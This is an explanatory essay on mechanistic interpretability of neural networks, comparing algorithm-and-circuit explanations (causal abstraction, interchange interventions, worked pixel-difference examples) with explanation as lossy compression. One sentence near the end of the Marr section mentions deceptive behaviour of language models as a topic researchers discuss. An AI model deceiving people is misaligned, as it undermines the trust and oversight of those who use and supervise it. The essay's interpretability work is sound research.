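# Explaining neural networks by algorithm and by circuit, and explanation as lossy compression

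## Background: what a network computes and what there is to explain

A neural network is a mathematical function built from a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers that determine what those steps do. An automatic training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are close to the desired ones. The people who train a network therefore know how it learned, but usually not how it gets its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's internal workings. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what these networks can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

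Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, networks that assign a picture a label such as "beagle". Barez and colleagues trace the modern effort to 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus visualised the inside of the classifier AlexNet and found that its early layers detected edges while deeper ones responded to more complicated patterns. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI began publishing studies of another classifier, InceptionV1, in which they followed small parts of the computation weight by weight.

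### From pixels to a label

A colour picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network transforms these numbers in a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation. To get it, the neuron multiplies each activation it receives from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In symbols:

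a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose a neuron receives three neighbouring pixels with weights −1, 0 and +1, and b is zero. If the brightnesses from left to right are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the activation is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the picture is mirrored, the sum becomes −0.7, which the ReLU turns into zero. The neuron responds (or "fires") where the picture brightens from left to right, so it is a crude edge detector. A positive weight excites it and a negative weight inhibits it. Without the ReLU, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

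An edge can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position. This operation is called convolution, and it lets one detector produce a map of activations. "A neuron" in InceptionV1 usually means the detector together with its map. A small grid of weights connects an earlier neuron to a later one, with 25 weights if the grid is 5 by 5. Each weight sets how strongly the earlier neuron's activation at one relative position raises or lowers the later neuron's activation.

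*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows such grids for neurons that detect curves. The positive weights from an early, simple curve detector to a later, better one with the same orientation lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. These grids are slightly simplified. Many of the neurons come after two convolutions in a row, and the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together, which leaves out one ReLU.

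The last layer outputs one score for each possible category, and the network's label is the category with the highest score. A computational graph represents the whole calculation, with a node for every quantity the network computes and an edge from each quantity to those computed directly from it.

### Features, and neurons with several meanings

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, either with a single neuron or with a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed weighted combination of several neurons in a layer. Curve detectors are single-neuron features. Olah and colleagues found a family of them in an early layer of InceptionV1, each tuned to curves of a different orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. As part of their evidence, they optimised an image to make one of these neurons fire, and the result was reliably a curve. They also rotated photographs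 that made one detector fire, and its activation faded while that of the detector for the next orientation rose. They accept that some rare second stimulus might also activate the neurons.

Deeper in the network, they found a neuron for cars that responds to car windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. This example suggests how the weights might encode a readable procedure.

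Other neurons are harder to interpret. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some subtle property, and concluded that the neuron has several unrelated triggers. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make the weights much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can examine them separately.

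The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Three levels for large language model cognition* (Angelou, 2025) describes this as a shortage of space, with more concepts to represent than neurons. Superposition is possible because an n-dimensional space has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. InceptionV1 seems to contain an example. The layer after the clean car neuron has no such neuron of its own and spreads the car feature across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same place.

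To recover the separate features, researchers now often train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites the studied network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If x is the list of activations in a layer and d₁, d₂, … are the dictionary's directions, the sparse autoencoder finds amounts f₁, f₂, …, nearly all zero, such that x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. According to Barez and colleagues, the method worked on models with billions of weights by mid-2024. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses the method has already assumed that features add up linearly and that only a few are active at once.

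### The complete trace

Suppose somebody wants to know why InceptionV1 labelled a photograph "beagle". A computer can print a complete answer, consisting of every pixel value, product, sum and ReLU, in order, down to the final scores. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation". If the network is a function f, the photograph is x and the label is y, the straightforward explanation is the trace of f(x), which amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. Every network has one for every input, with no gaps or errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that it is typically not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

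A convolutional layer that takes in 200 maps and puts out 100, using 5-by-5 grids of weights on 28-by-28 images, has 25 × 200 × 100 = 500,000 weights (these are round numbers, chosen for illustration). It applies each weight at 28 × 28 = 784 positions, so this one layer performs 392 million multiplications for a single photograph.

Besides being long, the trace covers only one input. If the photograph shifts by a few pixels, many of the entries change, even if the label stays the same, and the old proof doesn't apply to the new picture. The trace also doesn't distinguish the multiplications that matter to the label from those that cancel or vanish at the next ReLU, and none of them has a name like "ear".

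Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the network's internal working. The trace is perfectly faithful, so faithfulness cannot be the only thing people want. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for an explanation that is stated in terms of the features the network has learned and is compact enough to use.

This makes interpretability unusual among the sciences. Its observations are exact, its experiments are perfectly repeatable, and researchers can change any quantity inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a biologist knowing the precise reactions in every cell of the body, which would still leave most of biology to be worked out.

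The general point is older than modern networks. The neuroscientist David Marr made it in his book *Vision* (1982) with the example of gas in a bottle. Physicists describe the gas by its temperature, pressure and density rather than with one equation per particle, and then try to show that this description is consistent with the one in terms of particles. Marr proposed three levels of description for machines that process information, which cognitive scientists have used ever since and interpretability researchers have borrowed.

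### Marr's three levels

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. Explaining it at the computational level means stating what it does and why. It adds, because addition meets shoppers' expectations of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition, whatever goes on inside the machine.

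An explanation at the level of representation and algorithm describes how the device does it. A representation is a way of writing the quantities down. Thirty-seven, for example, can be written as 37, XXXVII or, in binary, 100101. An algorithm is a procedure that works on representations, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds nine. The choice of one affects the other. Arabic numerals make adding and multiplying easy, but multiplying with Roman numerals is hard.

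The implementation level concerns the physical form an algorithm takes. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the transistors in the till. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe using a standard algorithm that cannot lose. Because the levels depend on one another only loosely, he thought we have to work out which level each question belongs to. For instance, the coloured spot that lingers after one stares at a light bulb has to do mainly with the physical machinery of the eye.

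Trained networks fit this scheme awkwardly, most clearly at the lowest level, implementation. In a brain, the parts that compute are also the physical parts, so Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) can describe the implementation perspective as one on the neural details of the mechanism. But an artificial neuron is not a physical part of anything. If we copy InceptionV1's weights from a laptop to a data centre, the transistors are all different, but the activations are the same apart from rounding. Changing the weights on the same hardware gives a different network.

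Writers define the implementation level differently. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, include artificial neurons, circuits and the study of activations with sparse autoencoders. Angelou includes processors and memory units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include both the multiplications by the weights and the way the chips carry them out. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, allow for "a physical or software medium". They disagree here only about how to use a word, not about any fact about networks. But an explanation of why the photograph got the label "beagle" always involves the weights and almost never the chip. It therefore makes sense to use "implementation" to mean the network's computational graph, including the weights but not the hardware.

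The middle level needs a similar decision. Davies and Khakzar observe that without some interpretation of a network's internals, Marr's scheme applies to it only trivially. One can call the lists of activations the representation and the forward pass (the run from input to output) the algorithm, but this would just be the complete trace again. "Algorithm" has to mean a step-by-step procedure over named variables, such as "wheels below" and "windows above", that does not refer to particular neurons or weights.

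At the computational level, the top level of Marr's framework, people already know much of what there is to know about a network, because they chose its training objective. That objective can still explain some of what the network does. Ku and colleagues recount an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text and GPT-4 was trained to predict text. The objective explains the direction of the error, but not the steps by which the model arrives at it. The neuroscientist Pillow (2024) complains that Marr's framework unduly favours the computational level over the other two. For networks, at least, that preference would direct attention to the level where the least remains to be explained.

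The border between the top and middle levels is also not firm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. Researchers had disagreed about whether all such networks learn the same thing. The paper concludes that the networks have different circuits but share a more abstract solution. It places that solution at Marr's computational level but calls it the universal abstract algorithm.

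There are three positions on what should replace the trace. One is that an explanation has two parts, an algorithm and the circuit that runs it, and needs a rule connecting them. A circuit is a part of the computational graph with its weights. Another is that explaining a computation means compressing it into a description that takes fewer bits to write down but is slightly wrong. The opposing view is that trained networks have no short description, so anything short enough to read will leave out too much of what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who lean towards compression, concede that networks sometimes memorise answers or fall back on "bags of faulty heuristics". They conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems, but offer no argument for this.

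## The view that an explanation has two parts: an algorithm and the circuit that runs it

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask that an explanation of a network's behaviour identify both the algorithm the network follows and where in the network that algorithm runs. Their example is a network that recognises rectangles. Some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final part fires only if there are four right angles. A full explanation gives this procedure and identifies the neurons that carry out each step, along with the activations that count as "right angle found".

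In a smaller example we can check every number. Take two neighbouring pixels with brightnesses x₁ (left) and x₂ (right), and a network that measures how much they differ, whichever is brighter:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

At most one of the two hidden units is above zero for any input, so the output y is |x₁ − x₂|. This is the plain network. The algorithm uses named variables instead of units. P is the amount by which the left pixel is brighter, and Q is the amount by which the right pixel is brighter:

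P = max(0, x₁ − x₂), Q = max(0, x₂ − x₁), answer = P + Q

The two descriptions look the same only because the example is so small. In a real network, h₁ would be one unit among thousands, with untidy weights and no label.

### The circuit, the mapping and the consistency condition

Méloux and colleagues represent an explanation as a pair (S, τ). S is the circuit, which must contain at least one path from an input to an output. The algorithm is included through the mapping τ, which assigns a group of neurons to each of the algorithm's variables and gives a rule for computing the variable's value from that group's activations.

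Every value a variable can take must correspond to some activations, but other activations may have no corresponding value. The formal definition gives each variable a finite list of possible values, such as "right angle" and "no right angle". P and Q can instead be any non-negative number, but this doesn't affect the reasoning here. For the plain network, the mapping is P = h₁ and Q = h₂.

A mapping is consistent if two routes lead to the same value. One route runs a step of the network and then applies the mapping. The other applies the mapping and then runs the corresponding step of the algorithm:

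τ(network step applied to the activations) = algorithm step applied to τ(the activations)

For the input (9, 4), the network computes h₁ = 5, which the mapping turns into P = 5. The other route maps the pixels to 9 and 4, and the algorithm then computes P = max(0, 9 − 4) = 5, so the two routes agree. If P were assigned to h₂ instead, the network route would give P = 0 and the mapping would fail. The condition has to hold for every variable, including the intermediate ones, so it is stricter than requiring only the final answers to match.

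### What is missing from either part alone

A proposed algorithm is only a guess about how a network works until we locate the circuit that runs it. The difference between two pixels can also be computed by subtracting the smaller brightness from the larger, or by taking the positive square root of (x₁ − x₂)². All of these procedures give 3 for the input (2, 5). Many algorithms can solve the same task, so success at the task doesn't reveal which one a network uses. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give this as a common reason for looking inside networks. They add that behaviour still provides evidence, because different algorithms may fail differently on unusual inputs.

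A circuit without an algorithm is a shorter version of the complete trace, with the irrelevant parts removed but the remaining numbers still unexplained. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) mention a precedent from neuroscience in a paper on what interpretability can learn from studies of the brain. Researchers have mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to describe how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

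A bare circuit also hides what different networks have in common. Suppose we double the input weights of h₁ and halve its output weight:

h₁′ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = ½h₁′ + h₂

This rescaled network has different weights and activations, and so a different circuit, but it runs the same algorithm under the mapping P = ½h₁′. Only the algorithm describes what the two networks share. The mapping is just as necessary, because setting P to 5 means setting h₁ to 5 in the plain network and h₁′ to 10 in the rescaled one.

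### Testing an explanation by swapping values

Consistency on ordinary inputs can still be misleading. Here is a network with three hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(x₁), u₂ = ReLU(x₂), u₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = −u₁ + u₂ + 2u₃

Brightness is never negative, so u₁ and u₂ simply copy the pixels. If the left pixel is brighter, the output is −x₁ + x₂ + 2(x₁ − x₂) = x₁ − x₂. Otherwise u₃ is zero and the output is x₂ − x₁. The three-unit network therefore computes the same function as the plain one on every pair of pixels. (It would give itself away on negative inputs, an example of the odd cases that Williams and colleagues have in mind.)

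The activation of u₃ equals P on every input. The network doesn't add P to Q, but doubles u₃ and then subtracts the left pixel to correct for the excess. The two routes still agree for every possible pair of pixels if we assign P to u₃, and Q to the pair u₁ and u₂ with the rule Q = max(0, u₂ − u₁).

Davies and Khakzar describe the general form of this mistake when they discuss probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. A probe for P would work perfectly on u₃, but a successful probe shows only that the property can be predicted from the activations, not that the network uses it as the researchers suppose.

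To find out how the network uses a value, one has to change the value and see what happens. An interchange intervention does this with a value that the network itself produces on another input. The input that supplies the value is the source, and the input that receives it is the base; *Parasite Features* (2026) uses these terms, as do most papers on the subject. With (9, 4) as the source and (2, 5) as the base, the test of the plain network goes as follows:

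1. Run the network on the source and record h₁, which is 5.
2. Run it on the base, but overwrite h₁ with 5. The other unit, h₂, keeps its base value of 3, so the output is 5 + 3 = 8.
3. Do the same in the algorithm. P comes from the source and is 5, Q comes from the base and is 3, and the answer is 8.
4. Compare the two outputs. They agree.

No pair of pixels could make h₁ and h₂ both positive, so the swap puts the network in a state that ordinary inputs never produce. The test can therefore catch errors that we would miss by only observing the network on ordinary inputs.

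The rescaled network also passes, because its source value h₁′ = 10 gives ½ × 10 + 3 = 8. In the three-unit network, copying u₃ = 5 into the base run gives −2 + 5 + 2 × 5 = 13, but the algorithm gives 8, so this network fails under the mapping that assigns P to u₃.

Researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. If each pixel is either 0 or 1, there are four possible inputs and sixteen pairs. The plain network scores 16 out of 16. The three-unit network scores 10 out of 16, or 62.5%, but in all ten of those pairs u₃ has the same value on the source as on the base, so the swap changes nothing. In the other six pairs, the swap changes u₃ and the output is wrong. A middling score can therefore come entirely from swaps that change nothing, so it helps to know how many of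 the swaps had any effect.

A perfect score can miss an error in the mapping. If somebody described the rescaled network with P = h₁′ instead of P = ½h₁′, every swap would still give the right output, because a swap copies the activation without interpreting it. The consistency condition would expose the error, since on (9, 4) the mapping would give P = 10 and the algorithm P = 5. More generally, *PLOT* (2026) points out that a swap specifies what to do to the network but does not supply a rule for translating its activations into values of the algorithm's variables. A high score supports the proposed match on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an exact one. The score also compares only outputs, so it does not test the inner workings of the algorithm, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes.

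### What it takes to implement an algorithm

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this kind of test to answer the old philosophical question of what must be true of a brain, a computer or a network for it to implement a particular algorithm.

They begin by describing both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. A neural network already has this form, with units as variables. So does the pixel algorithm, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that any program can be written as a causal model. Intervening on a model means replacing one of its functions, usually with a constant. In an interchange intervention, the constant is the value the variable takes when the model runs on another input.

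Causal abstraction then requires two translations. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. If L is the network (the low-level model), H is the algorithm (the high-level model) and i is an intervention on L, the requirement is:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

"Run" is the state the model ends up in. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first, apply it to the algorithm and run that. Setting h₁ to 5 in the plain network on the input (2, 5) gives h₂ = 3 and y = 8, which translates into P = 5, Q = 3 and an answer of 8. The translated intervention sets P to 5 in the algorithm and gives the same result. The equation has to hold for every intervention that ω covers, so it includes every "what if" question about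 the network that we can use the algorithm to answer.

In the simplest kind of causal abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of units, and the groups don't overlap. Geiger and colleagues call this a constructive abstraction and work through a network that contains the pixel example twice. The network takes two pairs of numbers and must determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the numbers are equal in both pairs or different in both. Its first hidden layer has units for x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, each followed by a ReLU, and two more units that do the same for x₃ and x₄. The algorithm has a variable for "the first two are equal", which is true when the first two units have the same activation, and this happens only when both are zero. The mapping discards the size of the difference, and four other hidden units correspond to no variable. An abstraction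 can leave things out as long as what remains still responds correctly to interventions.

Geiger and colleagues designed that network by hand. In trained networks, groups of neurons seldom match an algorithm's variables so neatly. Researchers who trained a network on the same task found no such groups in it. They did find a match after rotating the axes of a hidden layer, which means describing the same activations by different weighted combinations of neurons. Geiger and colleagues call a reversible redescription of this kind a translation. They claim that a system implements an algorithm if, after a suitable translation, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system.

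The word "suitable" matters a great deal, and the three-unit network shows why. Describe its hidden layer with these combinations:

P = u₃, Q = −u₁ + u₂ + u₃, R = u₁

We can recover the three activations from P, Q and R. For non-negative inputs, Q is exactly max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output −u₁ + u₂ + 2u₃ is exactly P + Q. Setting P to 5 while Q and R keep their base values now means raising u₃ from 0 to 5 and lowering u₂ from 5 to 0. The output is then −2 + 0 + 10 = 8, which matches the algorithm. The network failed when each variable was assigned to a separate unit, but it passes when Q is a combination of all three units, so whether it implements the algorithm depends on which translations we allow.

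Taken to the extreme, this freedom makes the notion of implementation nearly empty. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this worry about computation in general decades ago. Geiger and colleagues discuss a recent theorem by Sutter and others that makes it more precise for neural networks. If a network solves a task and meets some mild conditions on its size and layers, then for any algorithm that solves the task, there is a translation under which the network implements that algorithm. These translations are extremely contrived, and Sutter and colleagues had great trouble finding them in experiments despite having proved that they exist.

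Geiger and colleagues accept this result and keep their definition. Even with a contrived translation, we can control the network through the algorithm's variables, and they think a minimal notion of implementation should guarantee only that. They argue that a good explanation must also help predict what happens on new inputs. Suppose a child solves the pairs task for shapes and faces by judging "same" or "different" within each pair and then comparing the two judgements. We would expect the child to manage up and down arrows too, because the child can judge them in the same way. A translation tailored to the known inputs gives us no basis for such a prediction.

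This is also a reason to prefer linear translations such as the one for the three-unit network. A later layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use a value stored as a weighted sum. Geiger and colleagues don't regard the restriction to linear translations as final, since small recurrent networks (which process a sequence step by step) sometimes store symbols in ways that no linear translation can separate.

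Their reply seems right, but it means that the two-part view's formal definition alone no longer separates good explanations from bad ones. The distinction also depends heavily on which mappings are admissible, and there is no settled rule for choosing them yet. In large networks, researchers generally relax the standard further by aiming for approximate abstraction, which requires most interventions, rather than all, to give the right result.

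### Searching for the circuit first or the algorithm first

Researchers can't try every algorithm on every part of a large network, so they settle on either the circuit or the algorithm before looking for the other. Méloux and colleagues call starting with the circuit "where-then-what" and starting with the algorithm "what-then-where".

In a circuit-first search, researchers look for a small part of the network that gives the same outputs as the whole. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes the ideal circuit as the one with the fewest edges that preserves the behaviour when all other edges are disabled. Méloux and colleagues measure how far a circuit falls short by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. To disable a component, researchers set its output to zero or to its average over some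 reference set of inputs. Davies and Khakzar consider the average sounder, because later parts of the network may depend on the component's usual output as if it were a constant.

Checking every possible circuit would take too long, so practical methods mostly test components individually. This can go wrong when components duplicate each other. If two units carry the same value and the network uses whichever is larger, removing either one has no effect, so a method that tests them separately will discard both.

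Once researchers have a circuit, they work out what its parts do, often by finding or generating the inputs that activate each part most strongly. OpenAI researchers studying InceptionV1 worked roughly in this order, identifying curve detectors and then reading the weights that lead to them.

The circuit-first order assumes that a sparse part of the network runs the algorithm for any given behaviour. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) attributes this assumption to the field as a whole. Méloux and colleagues support it by citing pruning studies, in which networks still performed well after researchers deleted many of their weights. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the original networks used only the weights that remained.

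A circuit explanation also depends on what counts as a part. Many studies of language models take attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, as the smallest unit. Davies and Khakzar warn that such studies will miss whatever the other components compute. They also question the assumption that each part performs a single operation, which polysemantic neurons violate.

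An algorithm-first search starts with a written algorithm and looks for somewhere in the network that passes the interchange test. The best-known method, Distributed Alignment Search, keeps the network's weights fixed and looks for a few directions in activation space that can stand for a variable of the algorithm. It swaps activations along the current directions, compares the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjusts the directions slightly to reduce the disagreement, repeating these steps many times as in ordinary training. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes this procedure and argues that Llama, a family of language models from Meta, uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months, which start again after December.

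This approach can find the right algorithm only if it is among the candidates. Méloux and colleagues know of no systematic way to choose candidates, and researchers have so far proposed a few by hand. A flexible search can also find directions that work only on the inputs used to find them. Geiger and colleagues think this problem grows as search tools become more powerful, so success on new inputs is stronger evidence than success on the original ones.

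In practice, the two orders overlap. Davies and Khakzar wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, every circuit found in a full-size language model had required a complete description of the algorithm beforehand. Even a search for a circuit may therefore begin with a guess about the algorithm. A search that really starts from the circuit is more likely to find a procedure that nobody had thought of. Starting from the algorithm commits the researcher to predictions in advance, which makes failure easier to recognise. Méloux and colleagues showed, with experiments on very small networks, that neither order guarantees a single answer.

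### Other ways of dividing the work

Davies and Khakzar divide interpretability differently. Semantic interpretation identifies the properties a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation identifies the operations it performs on them. In the pixel example, the finding that h₁ represents how much brighter the left pixel is is semantic, and the finding that the output adds h₁ to h₂ is algorithmic. Each finding contributes to both the "what" and the "where". The semantic finding supplies a variable and its entry in the mapping, and the algorithmic finding supplies a step and the connection that carries it out.

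Davies and Khakzar's division is useful for sorting research, since many studies find features without explaining what the network does with them. It is less useful for describing a finished explanation, because features alone don't show how the network reaches its answer, and operations can't be described without mentioning what they operate on. Davies and Khakzar suggest combining the two through causal abstraction, with representations as the nodes of a causal model and operations as its edges. In 2024 they cautioned that existing studies had either used toy models or intervened in only one layer, so none had followed an algorithm from layer to layer in a realistic network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) goes further and expresses many interpretability methods in terms of causal abstraction, including circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders.

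He and colleagues keep all three of Marr's levels. They give the example of a language model that makes its verbs agree with their subjects. At the computational level, the model can complete sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, it locates the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural, and chooses the matching verb form. At the implementation level, a set of neurons encodes the subject's number. He and colleagues accept that a single study may address only one level, but hold that understanding a system takes all three and that the levels must be consistent with each other.

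Méloux and colleagues' mapping makes this demand for consistency between the lower two levels precise. Their framework leaves out the top level because it takes the behaviour to be explained as given. For the pixel network, a top-level explanation might be that an edge can go from dark to light or from light to dark, so a detector should ignore the sign of the difference. S, τ and the algorithm don't include that reason. He and colleagues think interpretability researchers neglect questions at this level. The omission is harmless in this simple case, but it could matter when people don't yet know how to describe what a network is doing, as with the deceptive behaviour of language models, which He and colleagues discuss at length.

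### The objection that networks lack physical detail

Some philosophers of science would say that an algorithm and a circuit together don't amount to a mechanistic explanation. In their sense, a mechanism consists of parts and activities organised to produce something, as the valves and chambers of a heart pump blood. Carl Craver has defended a strict version of this view, in which a complete explanation must specify all the causally relevant parts, without gaps or placeholders. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes a similar position held by Marcin Miłkowski, who argues that no purely computational explanation can be complete and that one must also consider the physical system that does the computing.

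Artificial networks seem to fail this requirement. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2026) notes that a network's units are not physical parts of the machine that runs it, except on special brain-like hardware. The circuit was supposed to show where the algorithm runs, but it would then show only a place in a diagram.

Rabiza replies that such explanations are mechanism sketches, Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver's term for accounts that describe what a system's parts do but leave out some of their physical structure. The sketch still constrains the hardware, because any machine that runs the pixel network must be able to hold two separate values, h₁ and h₂, and vary them independently. Both transistors and mechanical parts can do this.

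He adds that a system can have functional parts even when it exists only on paper. His example, again from Piccinini, is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape and a device that reads and writes symbols on it. Describing how the tape and the device work together can explain what a Turing machine computes, even though nobody has built the machine. Rabiza allows that the hardware sometimes matters, for example when a large language model runs on a smartphone, or when an autonomous vehicle's hardware is inadequate for recognising images.

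A strict mechanist could accept all this and reply that a sketch is by definition unfinished. Rabiza concedes that functional analyses of networks fall short of full mechanistic explanations. But the missing detail would not help distinguish the plain network from the three-unit network, since both could run on the same chip. The networks differ in how their units combine and in what happens when someone overwrites one of the values, and the circuit and the mapping already contain that information.

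*From Maps to Metabolism* makes a related point that is harder to dismiss. A faithful mapping from a computational description to a mechanism may show only that the description fits well, not that the mechanism has computational properties of its own. The three-unit network supports this to some extent, since it implements P + Q under one admissible division of its hidden layer but not under another. Williams and colleagues are comfortable with this, as they reject the idea that a network has one true division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

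## The view that explaining a computation is compressing it, with some loss

The complete trace of how a network labels a photograph is exact but far too long to follow. On the compression view, explaining the network means finding a shorter computation that a person can run to get nearly the answer the network would give. The loss is whatever the network does that the shorter computation fails to reproduce.

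Image files work on the same principle. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin gives the example of a phone photograph that would take up about 25 megabytes as a list of pixel values but only about 3 as a JPEG. The JPEG no longer contains the original pixels, but few people can see the difference. This is lossy compression, which accepts some distortion in exchange for a shorter description, whereas lossless compression preserves the original exactly.

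The two-part view has no settled rule for choosing between mappings. One candidate, based on compression, is to choose the shortest explanation that is accurate enough, counting the mapping as part of its length. Contrived mappings can make a network count as implementing almost any algorithm, but they would presumably take a great many bits to write down, so this rule would select simpler ones.

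### What gets compressed

When AI researchers call a language model a compression, they usually mean a compression of its training data, as Conklin does. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) explain in *Why We Care About Understanding* that prediction makes compression possible because you don't have to store the next item in a series if you can predict it. In this sense, the network is a short description of the training data. Explaining the network requires compressing the network itself, which may not compress as well as the data did. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "opaque understanding" for systems that predict very well using models too complicated for anyone to grasp.

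It is also possible to compress the file that holds the weights. A commenter in the online discussion *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* shows how this differs from compressing what the weights do. The example is a two-by-two grid containing 0.587785, −0.809017, 0.809017 and 0.587785. A program that looks for patterns in digits may notice that the same ones recur. But anyone who asks what the grid does to a pair of numbers will find that it rotates them by a fixed angle, so a single angle can replace all four weights. (The commenter gives the angle as 36 degrees, but 0.587785 is the cosine of 54.)

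Sparse autoencoders compress a network's activations. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat the autoencoder's output as a message to be sent, and prefer the autoencoder that needs the fewest bits while keeping the error below a chosen limit. This is lossy compression of one layer's activations, and it doesn't explain how the network computes the next layer's activations from them.

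A description of the computation has to include those steps. Jenner's *Research agenda* (2023) proposes a theory of "abstractions of computations", which keep some information about the procedure a network follows and discard the rest. The discarded information can be about the output, such as every digit after the fifth significant one, or about the implementation, such as the sorting method when an outline of a program includes only the instruction "sort this list". Jenner notes that discarding information about behaviour always means discarding some about the implementation too, because the full implementation determines the behaviour.

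*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* similarly defines an interpretation as a causal graph that explains the network's computational graph and is much smaller. Outside AI, Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, apply lossy compression to anything that changes over time, such as a flock of birds. They look for a compressed state, a rule that moves this state forward in time, and a rule that turns it into a prediction. If the aim is to predict where the flock's centre will be, the compressed state can omit most of what the individual birds are doing.

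### The price of an error

The aim is to choose the explanation E that minimises

L(E) + β · D(E, N)

N is the network. L(E) is the description length of the explanation E, the number of bits needed to write it down in an agreed language. D(E, N) is the distortion, or how far the explanation's predictions differ from what the network does. β is the number of extra bits we would accept to remove one unit of distortion.

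The plain pixel network had weights of exactly 1 and −1. Training rarely produces such tidy numbers, so here is a noisier version:

h₁ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 0.98x₂), h₂ = ReLU(0.99x₂ − 1.01x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

The network has six weights, including the two output weights of 1. If we store each weight in eight bits, it can take 256 values, enough to cover the range from −1.28 to 1.27 in steps of 0.01, and the six weights take 48 bits. If we round every weight to −1, 0 or 1, each takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits and all six take about 9.5. The rounded network computes |x₁ − x₂|, and its two hidden units are the variables P and Q of the algorithm.

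At the other extreme is an empty description, which costs nothing and by convention predicts an output of zero. For three pairs of pixels, the descriptions compare as follows:

| Description | Bits | Output at (5, 2) | Output at (2, 5) | Output at (5, 5) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 48 | 3.19 | 2.93 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rounded weights | about 9.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.0345 |
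| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.27 |

The rounded description is off by 0.19, 0.07 and 0.25, so its mean squared error, the average of the squares of these numbers, is 0.0345. Rounding saves 38.5 bits and adds 0.0345 units of distortion, so it is worthwhile as long as β is below 38.5 / 0.0345, or about 1,100. If β is below about 1.5, the reduction in distortion doesn't justify even 9.5 bits, and the empty description is best. Of these three candidates, the rounded description is therefore best for any β between about 1.5 and 1,100.

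Jenner discusses the same two extremes. The full computation is a perfect abstraction of itself, and an abstraction with only one possible state is consistent with everything. Jenner excludes both by requiring an abstraction to be small and useful for predicting something we care about.

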